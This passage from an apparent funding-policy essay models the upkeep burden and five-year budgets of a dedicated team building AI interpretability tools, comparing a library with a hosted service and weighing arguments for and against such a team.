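| 1 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 |

If the team releases one tool at the end of each year, upkeep takes 15 of its 40 engineer-years over five years, leaving $8 + 6.5 + 5 + 3.5 + 2 = 25$ for new work. On the team's last day, the fifth tool has just come out, and the first four still need six engineers for upkeep, who would cost $1.2 million a year at $200,000 each.

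The team has much more time for new work if other people take over its tools. Suppose it maintains each tool for one year and then hands it to a new owner. It never has more than one old tool to look after, so it gets $8 + 4 \times 6.5 = 34$ engineer-years for new work. That is nine more than before, worth $1.8 million, so the team could spend several months arranging each handover and still gain time.

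The value of 1.5 for $m$ is an assumption. NDIF has about one engineer per product, and TransformerLens has one lead maintainer and volunteers. A team could therefore manage with a lower $m$ for a while, but a tool with only one engineer stops getting repairs when that person is ill or leaves.

Coding agents also reduce $m$. If they halve it to 0.75, five engineers remain for new work after four releases. But agents also make new tools quicker to build, and if the team uses the saving to release eight tools, only $8 - 8 \times 0.75 = 2$ engineers remain. The team therefore needs to limit how many tools it owns at once, however quickly it can write them.

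### An illustrative five-year budget

The following budget compares a library with a hosted service. The GPU prices are the November 2026 market prices from the earlier estimates, and all the other inputs are assumptions:

- An engineer costs $200,000 a year, including overheads. Salaries and GPU prices stay the same for five years.
- The library has four engineers in years 1 and 2, three in year 3, and two in years 4 and 5.
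- The service has four engineers in years 1 and 2 and three after that. From year 2 it also has one user-support specialist at $150,000.
- The library spends $50,000 a year on contractors who write documentation and answer questions.
- The library rents one H100 all year for routine tests and eight H200s for 100 hours a year to test large models. Together these cost about $31,000 a year.
- The service rents eight H200s for half of year 1 and all of the later years.
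- Outside specialists review the service's security in years 2 and 4, at $50,000 each time.
- The library pays a successor for four months of overlap ($67,000). The service sets aside $100,000 for closing down or moving.
- Each project keeps a reserve of 15%.

| Item, over five years | Library | Hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | $3,000,000 | $3,400,000 |
| Documentation and user support | $250,000 | $600,000 |
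| GPUs | $155,000 | $2,169,000 |
| Security reviews | None | $100,000 |
| Handover or closure | $67,000 | $100,000 |
| Reserve | $521,000 | $955,000 |
| **Total** | **$3,993,000** | **$7,324,000** |

The yearly totals, in thousands of dollars and excluding the reserve, show what a successor would have to pay. The year 6 total is based on nobody adding features.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
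|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 881 | 881 | 681 | 481 | 548 | 331 |
| Hosted service | 1,041 | 1,482 | 1,232 | 1,282 | 1,332 | 882 |

In year 6 the library has 1.5 engineers and its test GPUs. The service has two engineers and one node, with nobody whose main job is to help users.

The number of engineers matters most. One more engineer for all five years adds $1 million to either budget, more than either reserve. If GPU prices rise by a third, the service needs another $723,000 and the library only about $52,000. Donated supercomputer time could save the service up to $2.2 million, but the successor would need a donation too.

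The salary assumption could be too high or too low. OpenRefine is a free tool for cleaning up messy data, and its *2026 Funding Update and Budget Direction* (2026) puts the cost of one general-purpose developer at $140,000 to $160,000 a year. Engineers who can work on vLLM's internals probably have much better offers from AI companies. Marblestone and Gamick report that good people want to join FROs, but that FROs struggle to compete with large technology companies for some highly paid roles.

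Convergent Research's *About FROs* lists a permanent endowment as one possible outcome for an FRO. If an endowment can safely pay out 4% a year, another assumption, the library's year 6 budget would require

$$\frac{\$331{,}000}{0.04} \approx \$8.3 \text{ million}$$

and the service's would require about $22 million. Endowing the library would therefore cost about twice as much as building it. A funder who can't imagine paying that should at least decide who will pay the $331,000 each year.

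The two projects cost $11.3 million together, well below the $20 million at the bottom of Convergent's range, and the disclosed donations to the Lean FRO are also below $20 million. An interpretability tools team could therefore copy the useful parts of the FRO model, such as full-time engineers and a planned exit, without creating a full-sized FRO. A new organisation also has to hire managers, set up payroll and recruit a board, which makes more sense for 20 people than for four.

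### Is a dedicated team a good idea?

Supporters of such teams, including Marblestone and Gamick, argue that universities generally don't provide the engineering teamwork that shared tools require. Sloan came to a similar view from its own grants. A doctoral student needs to publish papers, and six months spent making a library's outputs match Hugging Face's to four decimal places may not lead to one.

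Both sources have a stake in the idea, since Marblestone and Gamick run Convergent and Sloan paid for the Lean FRO. NDIF is a partial counterexample, because a university leads it and employs engineers. But it required a $9 million award, so it doesn't show that universities can easily support such work.

Projects that maintain shared tools also have trouble raising money for general upkeep. OpenRefine reported in March 2026 that Sloan had not accepted its latest funding enquiry, and that the available grants were unlikely to sustain even one general-purpose developer. Funders preferred clearly defined technical work with milestones. This preference helps a team with an end date, whose work fits that description, but the team's successor will need money for general upkeep, which is harder to raise.

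Critics can reply that five years is far too long to plan ahead. nnsight's developers replaced its central design less than a year after describing it in a paper. A team that won a five-year grant in 2024 to write adapters by hand would have found by 2026 that Claude could write dozens of them in one set of changes. Lean's developers, whose FRO is one of the most successful, no longer commit to a plan a year ahead.

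Marblestone and Gamick's answer is to fix the aim and let the team change its route. This is sensible, but it weakens the fixed deliverable, which was supposed to let a funder tell whether the team had succeeded. A team that keeps revising its goals can always claim success. For interpretability tools, the four questions offer a compromise. The team can replace a candidate at any time, provided the new one also has an outside test and an owner. A funder could commit to two years first and pay for the next three only if at least one outside organisation has adopted something the team made.

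A more serious objection is that organisations build good tools when they need them. The UK AI Security Institute made vLLM-Lens for its own research, and Lin and his colleagues built interp-engine to run Neuronpedia. IBM's researchers built vLLM Hook because vLLM gave them too little access to a model's internal states for uses such as detecting hostile prompts from attention patterns (Ko and Chen, 2026, *vLLM Hook v0*). Because these organisations use their own tools, their developers quickly notice when something is slow or wrong. A separate team with no research of its own could spend a year on a tool that nobody wants.

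However, these organisations have also duplicated a lot of work. vLLM-Lens, interp-engine, vLLM Hook, DMI-Lib and nnsight's vLLM backend all have to match activations to the right request. None of the organisations has much reason to fund a shared test suite, or months of discussion with vLLM's developers about an official interface, because most of the benefit would go to the others. A dedicated team could do this work without competing with any of them.

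Lean is also an example of a tool that a company needs but wants someone independent to develop. Amazon's engineers told Computer Weekly that customers and regulators trust a proof more easily when they can inspect the tools behind it, and that Lean becomes more useful to Amazon as outsiders contribute. AI companies and government institutes could make the same argument about the software they use to audit models. This reasoning has led to little funding so far, and a team shouldn't count on such funding in its budget.

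The objection about need still matters for hiring. Each engineer could spend one day a week with a research group that uses the tools, running its experiments and fixing what breaks. For eight engineers, that is 1.6 full-time jobs, or $320,000 a year. This is a lot for a small team, but the team would lose more if it learned in year 4 that researchers had been using something else.

A two-year grant, with a possible extension, could fund three or four engineers to work on the shared tests, the vLLM interface and repairs to existing projects. The case for this is much better than the case for a team of eight that builds and owns a set of new tools for five years, which is weak. Four engineers for two years would cost $1.6 million, less than a quarter of the budget for the hosted service. Before signing the grant, the funder should ask the maintainers of TransformerLens, nnsight and vLLM whether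 they want the help and have time to review the code.
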